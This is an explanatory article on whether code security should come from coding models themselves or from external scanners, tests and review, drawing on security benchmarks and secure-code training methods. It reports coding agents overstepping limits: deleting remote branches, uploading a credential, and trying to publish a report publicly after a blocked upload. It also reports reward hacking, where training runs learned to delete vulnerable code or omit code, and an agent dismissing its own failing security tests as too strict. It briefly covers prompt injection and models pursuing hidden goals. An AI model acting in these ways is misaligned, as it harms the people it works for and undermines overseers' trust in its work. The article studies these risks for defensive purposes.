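# Should code security be enforced inside the model or by external scanners?

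## What does it mean to enforce code security inside the model or outside it?

Code security is the practice of keeping vulnerabilities out of programs. These are flaws that let someone make a program do what its owner did not intend, such as reveal a password file or run a stranger's commands. Most code security tools date from when people wrote all the code, but coding agents now write a large share of it. Coding agents are language models that read a project, edit its files and run commands until a programming task is done. The developer says what the software should do, and the agent decides the details, including those that security depends on.

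Enforcing code security inside the model means training or instructing it to write code without vulnerabilities, so security depends on the model's choices. Enforcing it outside means surrounding the model with checkers and barriers. A checker is anything outside the writing model that judges its code: a program, a test suite, another model, a proof tool or a person. A barrier limits what the agent can do, whatever the model chooses. A company can use both approaches, and the dispute is mostly about how much it can rely on each.

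### One request, from prompt to merge

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge et al., 2026) tests six leading models on programming tasks built from real vulnerabilities. One task concerns a configuration platform written in Java, whose users can export their settings as a ZIP archive of YAML files (a plain-text format) and later import them by uploading such an archive. Wu and colleagues removed the source file that does this and asked each agent to rewrite it from a 208-line specification. The specification requires the agent to parse each file in the archive as YAML but leaves the details to the agent, and it never mentions security.

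For this task, Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, read eleven other files for context, wrote 207 lines of code, compiled them and then wrote its own tests. Those tests exposed a bug in which the importer reported success on a corrupt archive even though it had imported nothing. Kimi-K3 fixed the bug and submitted its work with 33 checks passing. When Wu and colleagues then ran tests that the model had never seen, the code passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests.

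The cause was Kimi-K3's single call to the default parser in SnakeYAML, a Java library. That parser lets a YAML file name the type of object the program builds from it. Building certain objects has side effects, such as creating a file or contacting another computer, so whoever uploads the archive can trigger those actions on the server. NIST's *CVE-2022-1471*, the entry on this behaviour in the US government's vulnerability database, warns that it can let an attacker run code remotely and recommends using the library's safe parser and upgrading to version 2.0 or later. Version 2.0 addressed the unsafe default, as Snyk's *SnakeYaml 2.0* describes, so the danger is in projects that still use older versions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol chose the safe parser and passed both sets of tests. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 made the same mistake as Kimi-K3, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's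 file did not compile.

The importer's flaw is of a type listed in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weaknesses that the American non-profit MITRE first released in 2006, according to MITRE's *History* of the project. It falls under *CWE-502*, "Deserialization of Untrusted Data", which covers programs that turn outside data back into objects without making sure that the result is valid.

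There were eight chances to prevent or catch the flaw, and the first was during training. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol chose the safe parser without being told to, and suitable training might have led Kimi-K3 to do the same.

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of instructions by rerunning four of the models with one sentence added to every task, asking for code that was secure as well as functional. On deserialization tasks, three of the four then produced working, secure code about half the time, compared with 19% for all six models together without the added sentence. Kimi-K3 was not among the four, so the effect on its importer is unknown, but the results for the others suggest a roughly even chance that it would have been both working and secure.

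A developer can also intervene while the model is generating text. Some methods adjust the probabilities of the model's next words, which requires access to its internals. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that works from outside the model. Software runs a scanner each time the model completes a line. If the scanner raises an alert, the software deletes the offending line and everything after it, adds the warning to the prompt and has the model continue. Enforcement is then partly outside the model and partly inside it, because a separate program finds the problem and the model writes the replacement code. Kimi-K3 could have switched parsers before it finished the file, provided that the scanner recognised the unsafe call.

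More often, the scanner runs on finished code. A scanner, or static analyser, is a program that looks for vulnerabilities in source code without running it. Two widely used scanners have rules for this library. The documentation for CodeQL, GitHub's scanner, covers SnakeYAML in *Deserialization of user-controlled data* and recommends the safe parser. Semgrep, another scanner, has a public rule aimed at the default parser, *java.lang.security.use-snakeyaml-constructor.use-snakeyaml-constructor*. Wu and colleagues report no scanner run on this file, so it is unknown whether a scanner would have caught the mistake. Semgrep's rule might miss it, because the pattern, read literally, describes code that stores the parser in a variable before using it, and Kimi-K3 created and used the parser in a single expression.

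Tests run the program and check what happens. None of Kimi-K3's 33 checks tried a malicious file, while the four hidden security tests did. A single test of the kind in the project's own suite would have exposed the flaw. But someone has to think of writing that test, and the agent overlooked the danger both when it chose a parser and when it chose its tests.

In review, a person or a second model reads the change. A reviewer who knows SnakeYAML could spot the problem quickly, but one who doesn't will see a tidy file and a long list of passing checks. Three of the five models whose code compiled made the unsafe choice themselves, so which model reviews the code might matter a good deal.

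A sandbox enforces limits on the files, network addresses and credentials that an agent's commands can reach. Kimi-K3's sandbox was a container with no network access. It did not affect the flaw, which harms nobody until the importer runs on a live server. Similar limits around that server could have contained the damage from an attack, but they would not have removed the vulnerability.

The merge, when the change joins the project's main code, is the last point before shipping. Many teams put a review gate here, a point where code or an action needs approval before it can proceed. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026) lists the checks that its own agent's code goes through before the gate: the project's tests, CodeQL, a comparison of the code's libraries with a database of known vulnerabilities, a search for exposed passwords and keys, and a review by a model.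 The agent tries to fix any problems these checks find before it asks for review. Kimi-K3's importer would have passed functional tests like the benchmark's. The library check might have missed the problem too, because GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026) says that check applies to newly introduced libraries, and SnakeYAML was already part of the project. CodeQL or the reviewers would then have had to catch it.

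### Insecure code and harmful actions

With the importer, the agent delivers insecure code, and the harm comes later, when somebody exploits it. An agent can also do damage while it works, even if the code it delivers is flawless. People often treat these two risks as one, under the name "AI coding safety", but they need different defences.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes harmful actions from the company's internal log. Its agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds a case in which the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but an automated check blocked the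 attempt.

A scanner would not have helped in any of these cases, because it reads source files and a deleted branch leaves nothing in them to find. Likewise, a system that approves an agent's actions can miss vulnerable code. Auto mode, which the two posts describe, uses a model to approve or block an agent's commands in place of the user. It lets the agent edit files inside the project without this check, because developers can review those edits later. Kimi-K3's unsafe call was such an edit. This arrangement is reasonable as long as the review takes place, but a company that is asked about vulnerable code does not answer the question by pointing to its sandbox or approval system.

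### Mistakes, outsiders and disobedient models

An agent that writes a vulnerability or runs a destructive command has usually made an honest mistake. Anthropic distinguishes two kinds. The agent may misunderstand its surroundings, for instance by taking a shared resource for a test copy, or it may be overeager and use a credential it happened to find. In both cases it is trying to help. Kimi-K3's choice of parser looks like a simple mistake.

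Outsiders can also interfere, mainly through prompt injection. They plant text in material that an agent reads, such as a web page, a project file or the output of a command, and the agent follows the text as if it were an instruction. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, distinguishes this from accidental damage and worries about it more.

Finally, the model may work against its instructions to pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for this behavior.

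An unsafe parser might end up in a project because the model overlooked the danger, because a planted note steered it there, or because the model deliberately created a way in. A scanner that recognises the unsafe code will flag it in every case, but the cause affects how far a reviewer can trust everything else. An honest agent's explanations and tests are useful evidence, if incomplete, whereas an agent under someone else's influence may produce explanations and tests that serve the attack. Anyone trying to get a flaw through will also look for the checker's weaknesses, which honest mistakes do not target. For this reason, Anthropic designed auto mode so that the model approving commands sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's commentary, which could otherwise talk it into a bad decision.

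### Recall and precision

Two numbers describe how well a checker finds insecure code. Suppose an agent writes 100 programs, 40 of them insecure, and a scanner flags 30 of the 100. The figures in this table are invented for illustration.

| | Insecure | Secure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Recall is the share of insecure programs that the checker flags, here 20 out of 40, or 50%. Precision is the share of flagged programs that are insecure, here 20 out of 30, or about 67%. Vulnerabilities ship when recall is low, and when precision is low, developers spend time on false alarms and eventually stop reading the alerts.

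A scanner can get high recall by flagging everything. If it flagged all 100 programs, its recall would be 100%, but its precision would be 40%, the same as choosing programs at random. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of the programs were insecure to begin with. Lunghi and colleagues found a real case close to this extreme. They ran two scanners on working programs that the model DeepSeek-V4.1-flash had written for a set of Python tasks, and used another language model to judge which programs were insecure. Recall was 93.8%, but the scanners flagged almost 90% of all the programs. Their precision was 47.6%, and 45.5% of all the programs were insecure, so a flag gave the developer almost no information about whether a program was insecure.

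### The case for each side

One argument for enforcing security inside the model is that the model has context a scanner lacks. An agent that has read the specification knows that the YAML files come from an upload, and it can choose the safe parser as it writes the code. Claude Fable 5 lost no functionality by making that choice, and there was no alert to investigate or code to repair afterward. A scanner applies its rule whether or not the rule suits the task. In one of Lunghi and colleagues' experiments, a rule flagged a network setting that the specification required, and the models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, even though they had instructions to put the task first. Pattern-matching rules also cannot detect some flaws, such as a missing permission check, because whether a check is needed depends on what the program is for. A model has the information to avoid these flaws, although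 Wu and colleagues found that current models seldom do when nobody states the policy.

The argument for external checks is that they don't depend on the model having written secure code. Kimi-K3 was careful, but its own tests had the same gap as its code. An independent check may not share that gap. When a check's rules are public, as with Semgrep's rule, anyone can also read them, see which code they describe and propose a correction. Nobody can tell from reading a model's parameters which parser it will choose next time. One secure result is also weak evidence that a model will avoid the same vulnerability in other tasks. Wu and colleagues set each vulnerability in three tasks of different sizes, and the best model avoided it in all three only 12% of the time.

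Outside checks also work on code from any author. In June 2026 GitHub extended the automatic checks on its own Copilot agent to code from other companies' agents, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex. A team can keep its scanner when it changes models, and can also run it on code that people write. GitHub's process still depends partly on the model, however, because the agent that wrote the code also tries to fix the problems the checks find.

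## How secure is the code that models write without outside checks?

The more vulnerabilities a model leaves in its code, the more a scanner or reviewer has to catch. Researchers have measured these vulnerabilities since at least 2021, when Hammond Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*. According to Wu and colleagues' summary of the study, about 40% of Copilot's completions in security-relevant situations were vulnerable. Those completions averaged only about 20 lines, and later benchmarks use larger tasks. BaxBench, released by Mark Vero and colleagues in 2025, has models build the server side of a web application and then runs attacks against it. SusVibes, released by Songwen Zhao and colleagues the same year, turns repaired vulnerabilities in Python projects into 186 tasks for coding agents, with solutions that average 175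 lines.

The Last Secure Code Benchmark, the source of the YAML importer, covers more languages and larger jobs than any of these.

### How the benchmark works

Wu and colleagues, who work mostly at Alibaba and the National University of Singapore, started from 150 vulnerabilities in real software. They took 115 from public records, and security experts recreated the other 35 from flaws in their own companies' Java code. The researchers turned each vulnerability into three tasks, for a total of 450 in Java, C, C++, JavaScript, Python, PHP and Go. The smallest task removes only the functions that contained the flaw, leaving a median of 94 lines to rewrite. The next removes whole files (480 lines), and the largest removes a much bigger part of the project (2,480 lines), sometimes all of it. The specifications describe what the code should do and never mention security.

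Hidden tests then grade the result. The functional tests check that the program works, and the security tests attack it while it runs. The main score is the joint pass rate, the share of tasks for which the code passes both kinds of test. Security tests alone would be a poor measure because a program that does nothing is hard to attack and could score well.

Many of the security tests that came with the public vulnerabilities only searched the source code for certain words, so a model could pass by adding those words in a comment. The experts rewrote the tests and checked that the new ones failed the original vulnerable code, passed the repaired code, and failed a copy of the vulnerable code with the repair pasted in as comments. A failed security test is therefore good evidence of a real flaw, and stronger evidence than a scanner's alert.

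One of the tested models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, helped write the tests and drafted the specifications. It finished third of six, so there is no obvious sign that its role helped it.

### Most of the working code was vulnerable

Each agent worked alone, without network access, at its highest reasoning setting, and had one attempt at each task. The table's last column shows the results of the rerun with the one-sentence security reminder.

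| Model | Code works | Works and is secure | Works and is secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | not run |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | not run |

Kimi-K3 produced working code most often but secure code least often. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was by far the worst at producing programs that ran, but 24.5% of its working code was secure, about the same share as for Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3. A model's skill at writing working code appears to be a poor predictor of whether that code is secure.

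The benchmark measures how often a model, without being warned, avoids a security mistake that an earlier developer made. Every task contains an opportunity for such a mistake, but a lot of ordinary code does not. Wu and colleagues also picked the hardest public vulnerabilities first, favouring large projects and flaws whose repair touched many lines and files. These numbers therefore do not mean that three quarters of everything Claude Fable 5 writes is vulnerable.

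Larger tasks did not consistently make the code less secure. GPT-5.6-Sol's joint pass rate rose from 20.0% on the smallest tasks to 30.7% on the largest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell from 22.7% to 16.0%, but mainly because more of its programs failed to work. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to follow the surrounding structure and so recreates the vulnerable original, whereas an agent starting from scratch chooses its own checks.

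Memorisation may also contribute to the models' failures. When the experts examined 20 failed attempts by each model, they found that GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the project's original code from memory, including the flaw, and that Claude Fable 5 did this more than any other model. Memorisation seems to have lowered the benchmark scores here, rather than inflating them as people usually fear, because the code they had memorised was vulnerable.

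Working longer didn't help either. Claude Fable 5 took the fewest turns (steps in which the agent reads, edits or runs something) and had the best joint pass rate, while Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 took about twice as many and did worse. For most models, secure attempts were about as long as vulnerable ones. The extra effort seems to have gone into making the code work. Kimi-K3's own tests sometimes exposed a security problem, but it left the problem unfixed on the grounds that the test was too strict.

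### Local checks and unstated policies

The models avoided some kinds of flaw far more often than others. This table pools all six models.

| Type of flaw | What goes wrong | Vulnerabilities tested | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | The program reads or writes memory it should not | 24 | 34.3% |
| Path and file handling | An outsider chooses which file the program opens or stores | 24 | 24.3% |
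| Injection | Outside text becomes part of a command, query or page | 40 | 23.9% |
| Deserialization | Outside data turns into unsafe objects | 7 | 19.0% |
| Access control | Someone does what only others may do | 24 | 18.3% |
| Input validation | The program accepts input it should refuse | 16 | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | An outsider makes the server fetch something for them | 7 | 2.4% |
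| Information exposure | The program reveals data it should withhold | 8 | 0.7% |

All six models failed almost every time on two types of vulnerability. Together, they avoided information exposure once in 144 attempts and server-side request forgery three times in 126. These results rest on only 15 vulnerabilities, so a different selection could easily change the exact percentages.

Wu and colleagues attribute the pattern to where the defence comes from. Preventing memory errors usually takes a small check right beside the code that the agent is writing, and a careful programmer includes it whether or not they are thinking about security. Preventing the errors at the bottom of the table depends on a policy that the specification never states, such as which data a response may contain.

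One task from libheif, an image library, shows the first case. The code has to follow a list of references from one image to another, and the list may be empty. Qwen3.8-Max wrote a loop that stops when the list runs out. Its log contains nothing about security or even the empty list. Five of the six models included some version of this check. GPT-5.6-Sol omitted it, as the original developers had, and its program crashed on malformed images.

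By contrast, all six agents left out a security check in a task from LocalAI, a program for running AI models on one's own server. The function in this task fetches whatever is at an address the user supplies, and the address can point to a file on the server's own disk. The missing check, which is in the project's own fix, makes sure that the file is inside the models folder. GPT-5.6-Sol's code passed all 12 functional tests but failed all 11 security tests, and it let users read the server's system files.

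It seems fair to fault the agents for breaking a rule that nobody gave them, because no plausible owner wants strangers to read the server's system files. A human programmer could have asked the project's owner which files users may read, whereas the researchers had turned off the agents' means of asking questions. But the agents did not need to know the exact policy to see that some restriction was necessary.

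The explanation fits the top and bottom of the table better than the middle. The models avoided code injection, in which a program runs text from an outside source as code, only 4.9% of the time, although its danger hardly depends on a project's private policy. Missing authentication, where the program fails to check who is making a request, looks like a policy flaw, yet the models avoided it in 33.3% of attempts, though that figure comes from just two vulnerabilities. The vulnerability types also differ in programming language and repair size, either of which could explain part of the pattern.

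### Unused knowledge and missing knowledge

A model may write a vulnerability because it lacks the knowledge to avoid it, or because it has that knowledge but doesn't apply it without a reminder. The reminder run helps to separate these causes. The added sentence named no flaw or remedy, so any improvement it produced came from knowledge the models already had.

By that measure, three of the four models had a lot of unused knowledge. GPT-5.6-Sol gained 21.5 percentage points, GLM-5.3 16.9 and Qwen3.8-Max 15.6, and their code worked about as often as before. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 1.1 points, or five tasks out of 450, which could easily be chance with one attempt per task. For the other three, one sentence helped far more than extra turns had, and adding it takes almost no effort. An agent's standing instructions should normally include such a sentence.

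Even with the reminder, GPT-5.6-Sol failed more than half the tasks, and the other models did worse. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that current models still lack knowledge of secure coding. They may be right, but a test that uses only a general reminder cannot establish that. A model can have detailed knowledge of server-side request forgery and still fail to recognize that the function it is working on is vulnerable to it. It can also recognize the risk but have no information about which addresses the owner wants to allow.

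The results by type of flaw support these other explanations more. With the reminder, the three models that improved reached about 50% on memory safety, path handling and deserialization, which all have standard fixes. They stayed near the bottom on server-side request forgery and information exposure, where someone must first decide what to allow. Repeating the test with the policy stated in the specification would help settle the matter. If the models then wrote secure code, the fix would be better specifications as much as better training.

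### Do other tests agree?

Two other studies found a wide gap between working code and secure code. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a study in which Ilya Kabanov tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and two Gemini models on 200 tasks from two established benchmarks. The models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation, but only 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task tested for. Checkmarx, which sells application security products, paid for the study but says it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions.

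*DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 307 tasks in Python, C++ and JavaScript. Each task was described in plain English, with no existing project or function name to start from. The best model had a joint pass rate below 15% in every language, but its code worked for only about 39% of the Python tasks, so many of its failures had nothing to do with security. Its low score is therefore not directly comparable with those of Wu and colleagues, whose agents nearly always produced working code.

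*DUALGAUGE* is more useful for judging whether better models alone will fix the problem. Patir and colleagues compared 42 model configurations that differed in size, reasoning length, specialisation for code and other factors. None of these factors reliably raised the joint pass rate. They also tested three coding agents, Codex, OpenHands and Claude Code, and two of the three did no better than a comparable model answering directly. An agent's main advantage is that it can run code and learn from the results, but these tasks gave it no project or test suite to run.

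The security verdicts come from a language model, which is a weakness, but tests that only compare outputs can miss insecure behavior. In one example, two programs receive a file path that they should reject, and both return the same empty answer. One refuses the path straight away, while the other tries to open the file and happens to fail, a difference that appears only in a record of what each program did.

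### Veracode's series

The most widely quoted numbers come from Veracode, a company that sells code scanners and has published results since July 2025. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes the method. A model completes a function from a comment that says what the function should do, and the prompt does not mention security. There are 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages and four flaws. The flaws are SQL injection (outside text alters a database query), cross-site scripting (outside text runs as code in another visitor's browser), log injection (outside text corrupts the program's records) and weak cryptography. Veracode then runs its own scanner on the completed code.

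The average hardly moved for most of the series. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) put it at 55% in the spring of 2026 and 56% in July, when GPT-5.5 led with 68%. In October, Veracode (2026) announced the "first meaningful gain", to 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%. The six models that Wu and colleagues tested included neither of these newer ones.

The gain looks smaller on inspection. In *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, Vonk (2026) could not reconcile the October average with the results for each flaw. The table adds the spring figures and the mean across the four flaws.

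| | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |
| Mean of the four | 49% | 49% | 50% |
| Average that Veracode reports | 55% | 56% | 62% |

Between July and October the reported average rose by six points, but the mean of the four flaws rose by only about one. Vonk suggests that Veracode may weight the flaws differently or have more tasks for some than for others. But Veracode says it has 20 tasks for each flaw, so the last two rows should match, and they already differed in the spring. The breakdowns may cover a different set of models from the average. Whatever the reason, the six-point gain is weak evidence that models have become much safer.

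Vonk also points out that Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so part of the rise may come from the addition of strong new models. Veracode's announcement compares the record score of 73% with a "previous high of 68%", but Veracode's *2026 GenAI Report Infographic* (2026) gives the previous year's leader 72%. The best score has therefore risen by one point in about a year.

When a scanner decides what counts as secure, its false alarms lower a model's score and the flaws it misses raise it. The effect can be large, as with Lunghi and colleagues' scanners, which flagged almost 90% of one set of programs. Veracode gives no error rate for its scanner on these tasks, and it reports whether the code is syntactically correct but not whether it does what it was meant to do. The company also has a commercial interest in low scores. In October 2025, after presenting its findings,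 it recommended scanning continuously and automating repairs with tools such as its own Veracode Fix. These problems don't make the results false, but they are a reason to give more weight to tests that attack the running program.

Veracode's explanation of why models avoid some flaws more often than others also looks doubtful given Wu and colleagues' newer benchmark. Veracode argues that models recognise familiar patterns, such as an unsafe database query, but cannot follow data through a program, which is necessary to prevent cross-site scripting. This implies that cross-site scripting should always be the harder flaw to avoid, but in Wu and colleagues' results the joint pass rate was higher for cross-site scripting (31.5%) than for SQL injection (19.4%). A short exercise with a database query has a textbook answer, while the queries in Wu and colleagues' tasks come from large projects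 whose developers got them wrong. How hard a flaw is to avoid seems to depend at least as much on the surrounding code as on the type of flaw.

Veracode found mixed evidence that larger models and models that reason before answering write more secure code. In July, large models averaged 53% and small ones 51%, while reasoning models scored 56% and the rest 51%. The clearest exception was OpenAI's GPT-5 series with extended reasoning, which reached 70% to 72% in 2025. Reasoning may help some models, but Patir and colleagues' wider comparison suggests that it does not do so reliably.

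### Are people any better?

These results do not show that AI writes worse code than people do. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) repeats the claim that AI-generated code introduces 2.74 times as many vulnerabilities as human code, and credits it to Veracode's 2025 report. But Veracode's description of its method includes no human programmers, so the figure cannot have come from its 80 tasks and is best not used until someone traces its source.

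The Last Secure Code Benchmark cannot settle whether models or programmers write more secure code either. The developers who originally wrote the code would score zero on it, because Wu and colleagues selected only code that was found to be vulnerable. That score would not measure how often those developers wrote secure code elsewhere. A fair comparison would give programmers and models the same specifications, without mentioning security, and grade their code with the same hidden tests.

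## How are models trained to write secure code, and what does it gain?

Training is meant to make a model use the security knowledge it already has without a reminder, and to add the knowledge it lacks. The early methods often made code safer by making it stop working, and researchers took some time to notice this.

### Fine-tuning on repaired vulnerabilities

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of chosen examples. For secure coding, the natural examples are vulnerabilities that developers have already fixed, because each fix provides vulnerable and fixed versions of the same code.

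SVEN, which Jingxuan He and Martin Vechev published in 2023, learns from such pairs. It trains a short series of vectors instead of adjusting the whole model. The software places these vectors ahead of the user's prompt, where they influence everything the model writes. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) reports that SVEN raised the share of secure programs written by CodeGen-2.7B, a small coding model, from 59% to 92%.

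SafeCoder (He et al., 2024) adjusts the model's parameters by training it on vulnerable code and its fixes, mixed with the ordinary examples that teach a model to follow instructions. Good examples of vulnerable code and its fixes are scarce. *ProSec* (Xu, Su et al., 2024) reports that SafeCoder got only 465 entries from 145 million code changes on GitHub. Programmers catch many of their mistakes before saving their work, so those mistakes never appear in public.

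### Preference training on manufactured mistakes

Xu and colleagues got round the shortage by having the model being trained generate the vulnerable code itself. For a given CWE type, a second model lists situations in which that flaw tends to arise and works them into ordinary programming requests. The model being trained answers each request several times, and a static analyser picks out the vulnerable answers. The model then repairs its vulnerable code using a description of the flaw. If the analyser finds nothing wrong with the repair, the two versions become a training pair. Preference training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the repaired version relative to the vulnerable one.

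A model trained only on these pairs learns to add protection everywhere. For instance, code that makes text safe to show on a web page can garble text that a program only prints to the command line. ProSec therefore adds pairs based on ordinary requests, in which the plain answer is preferred to the heavily protected one.

The balance between the two kinds of pair affects both the security of the model's code and its general programming ability. When Xu and colleagues kept only a tenth of the ordinary pairs, the vulnerable share of the model's code fell from 41% before training to 6%, but its score on general programming tasks fell from 43% to 15%. With the full recipe, the vulnerable share was 25% and the general score was 45%.

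In the main experiment, ProSec cut the vulnerable share of CodeLlama-7B's code from 52% to 26%, while training on SafeCoder's data cut it to 40%. General programming scores rose slightly.

Xu and colleagues also compared training with an outside check, in which a static analyser sent an untrained model's code back for repair. After up to five rounds of revision, 26% of the code was still vulnerable, about the same as the trained model's 25% on its first attempt. After up to ten rounds, the figure was 19%. Training therefore saved several rounds of revision per request, but the outside check did better when allowed up to ten. These figures rely on static analysis and don't measure whether the code still worked.

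### Safer code that no longer worked

ProSec, like SafeCoder before it, measured security on one set of tasks and general programming ability on another. A model can do well on both and still write useless code for the security tasks.

In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) found that CodeLlama-7B scored 26% on a general programming benchmark both before and after ProSec training. However, its average functionality score on the tasks of a security benchmark fell from 36% to 14%.

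The SecCoderX paper combines security and functionality in one number, the effective safety rate. Each program gets a functionality score between 0 and 1, which counts only if the program is secure, and the rate is the average over all tasks. It is more lenient than a joint pass rate because a secure program that passes half its tests earns half a point instead of none. The table averages the results on two security benchmarks, and its last column shows the paper's own method, SecCoderX.

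| Model | Before training | SafeCoder | ProSec | SecCoderX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 20.0% | 17.2% | 11.6% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 28.4% | 19.5% | 13.1% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.5% | 20.2% | 20.5% | 35.8% |

The two earlier methods lowered the effective safety rate by 14% to 54% in relative terms, so a developer would have been better off with the original models.

Wu, Du and colleagues were testing competitors to their own method, which is a reason for some caution. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) had no method of their own to promote, and they found much the same thing in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*. They tested SVEN, SafeCoder and two methods that don't change the model's parameters, using two sets of more than 1,100 Python tasks. A program counted as a success only if it passed its tests and none of three scanners flagged it. Most of the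 methods lowered the success rate.

The researchers then read some of the code to find out why. With the model DeepSeek-Coder, SVEN turned 69 working but vulnerable programs into broken ones that counted as secure because they raised no alert. In 52 of them, it had simply removed the vulnerable part. SafeCoder did this in 12 of 20 such cases. Some of SVEN's other output was gibberish, such as one word repeated over and over.

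*Position* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which 71.9% of SVEN's programs passed a security check but only 29.1% were both secure and working. Even the lower figure may be too high, since it relies heavily on CodeQL, which can miss flaws. In the paper's own example, SVEN wrote code that turns untrusted data into objects, the same type of flaw as in the YAML importer, and CodeQL did not flag it.

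These results concern small models, most of them several years old. More recently, *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reran 66 published techniques for improving generated code on Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. It compared them with a simple external check, in which the unmodified model writes about four versions of each program and a ranking program that relies partly on static analysis picks one. Of the 29 techniques aimed at security, 23 triggered fewer alerts than this baseline, but only six produced more code that was both secure and working.

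Ten of the 66 techniques retrain the model, though not all ten are about security. None beat the baseline on every measure the technique was meant to improve. The comparison somewhat disadvantages training, because a trained model usually writes one version where the baseline writes four. Three of the ten did better than a baseline that writes two versions. Even so, a company that already has a scanner should try generating a few versions and picking the best before paying to retrain a model.

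### Rewards for secure code

SVEN, SafeCoder and ProSec train a model on a fixed set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new code throughout training. It answers the same request several times, a program gives each answer a reward, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The model can therefore find its own ways of writing secure code, but it can also learn to earn the reward with insecure code.

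In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) teach the model security rules before this stage. They show it the rules that apply to a request, have it reason through them before answering, and keep the answers that pass automatic checks. Fine-tuning on those answers teaches the model to recall the rules unaided. In one of their examples, which would have helped with the YAML importer, the model is asked to load a YAML file in Python and should remember the danger of unchecked input and choose the safe loading function.

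In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, secure code at first earned a reward of 1 and vulnerable code 0. Models learned to answer without code, since such answers always counted as secure. Liu and colleagues then gave full reward only to answers that contain code. A refusal earns 0.8, because the model should turn down malicious requests and because no code is better than vulnerable code. They report that their 32-billion-parameter model was safer than OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Safety here includes refusing to help attackers as well as writing secure code, so the result does not show how much secure coding alone improved.

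Other methods change the reward or the reasoning. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) describes REAL, whose reward adds a static analyser's result to the share of functional tests passed. *SecPI* (2026) trains reasoning models to think about security without being reminded. It reports up to 9% more programs that are both secure and working, and training a 32-billion-parameter model cost less than $100.

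### SecCoderX's reward, term by term

SecCoderX has the most elaborate defence against useless code. Wu, Du and colleagues start from collections of known vulnerabilities. For each vulnerability, a language model describes projects where such code might appear and writes programming requests likely to lead to the flaw. The resulting 24,000 requests cover 24 CWE types and five languages.

Functional tests for so many requests would be expensive, so the reward never runs the code. It compares the new program with the program that the model wrote for the same request before training. It has four ingredients:

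- The detector term is 2 if a separately trained model finds no flaw, and 0 otherwise. This is the only direct incentive to write secure code.
- The length term is 1 if the new program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the original. It is −0.5 if the program is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 for any larger change. It stops the model from deleting the vulnerable code, while leaving room for the extra lines that most repairs need.
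- The similarity score runs from 0 to 1 and compares the structure of the two programs, ignoring the names of variables. It stops the model from writing a different program that happens to be safe.
- The format term is 1 if the model marks its code off from the surrounding text in the usual way. It prevents malformed answers.

The total is:

format + detector + length + detector × length × (1 + similarity)

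The last part, the product, matters most. It is large only when the program is both secure and close to the original. The table applies the formula to five possible answers, with similarity scores invented for illustration.

| Answer | Detector | Length | Similarity | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw repaired, little else changed | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 7.6 |
| Secure, similar length, entirely different structure | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
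| Original program, flaw included | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Flaw deleted along with 40% of the program | 2 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Almost nothing left | 2 | −2 | 0 | −3 |

Deleting the flaw along with 40% of the program scores lower than leaving the program alone, which removes the incentive behind the failures that Dai and colleagues found. One odd side effect of the formula is that when the length term is negative, a higher similarity score lowers the total, so a shortened program is penalized for resembling the original.

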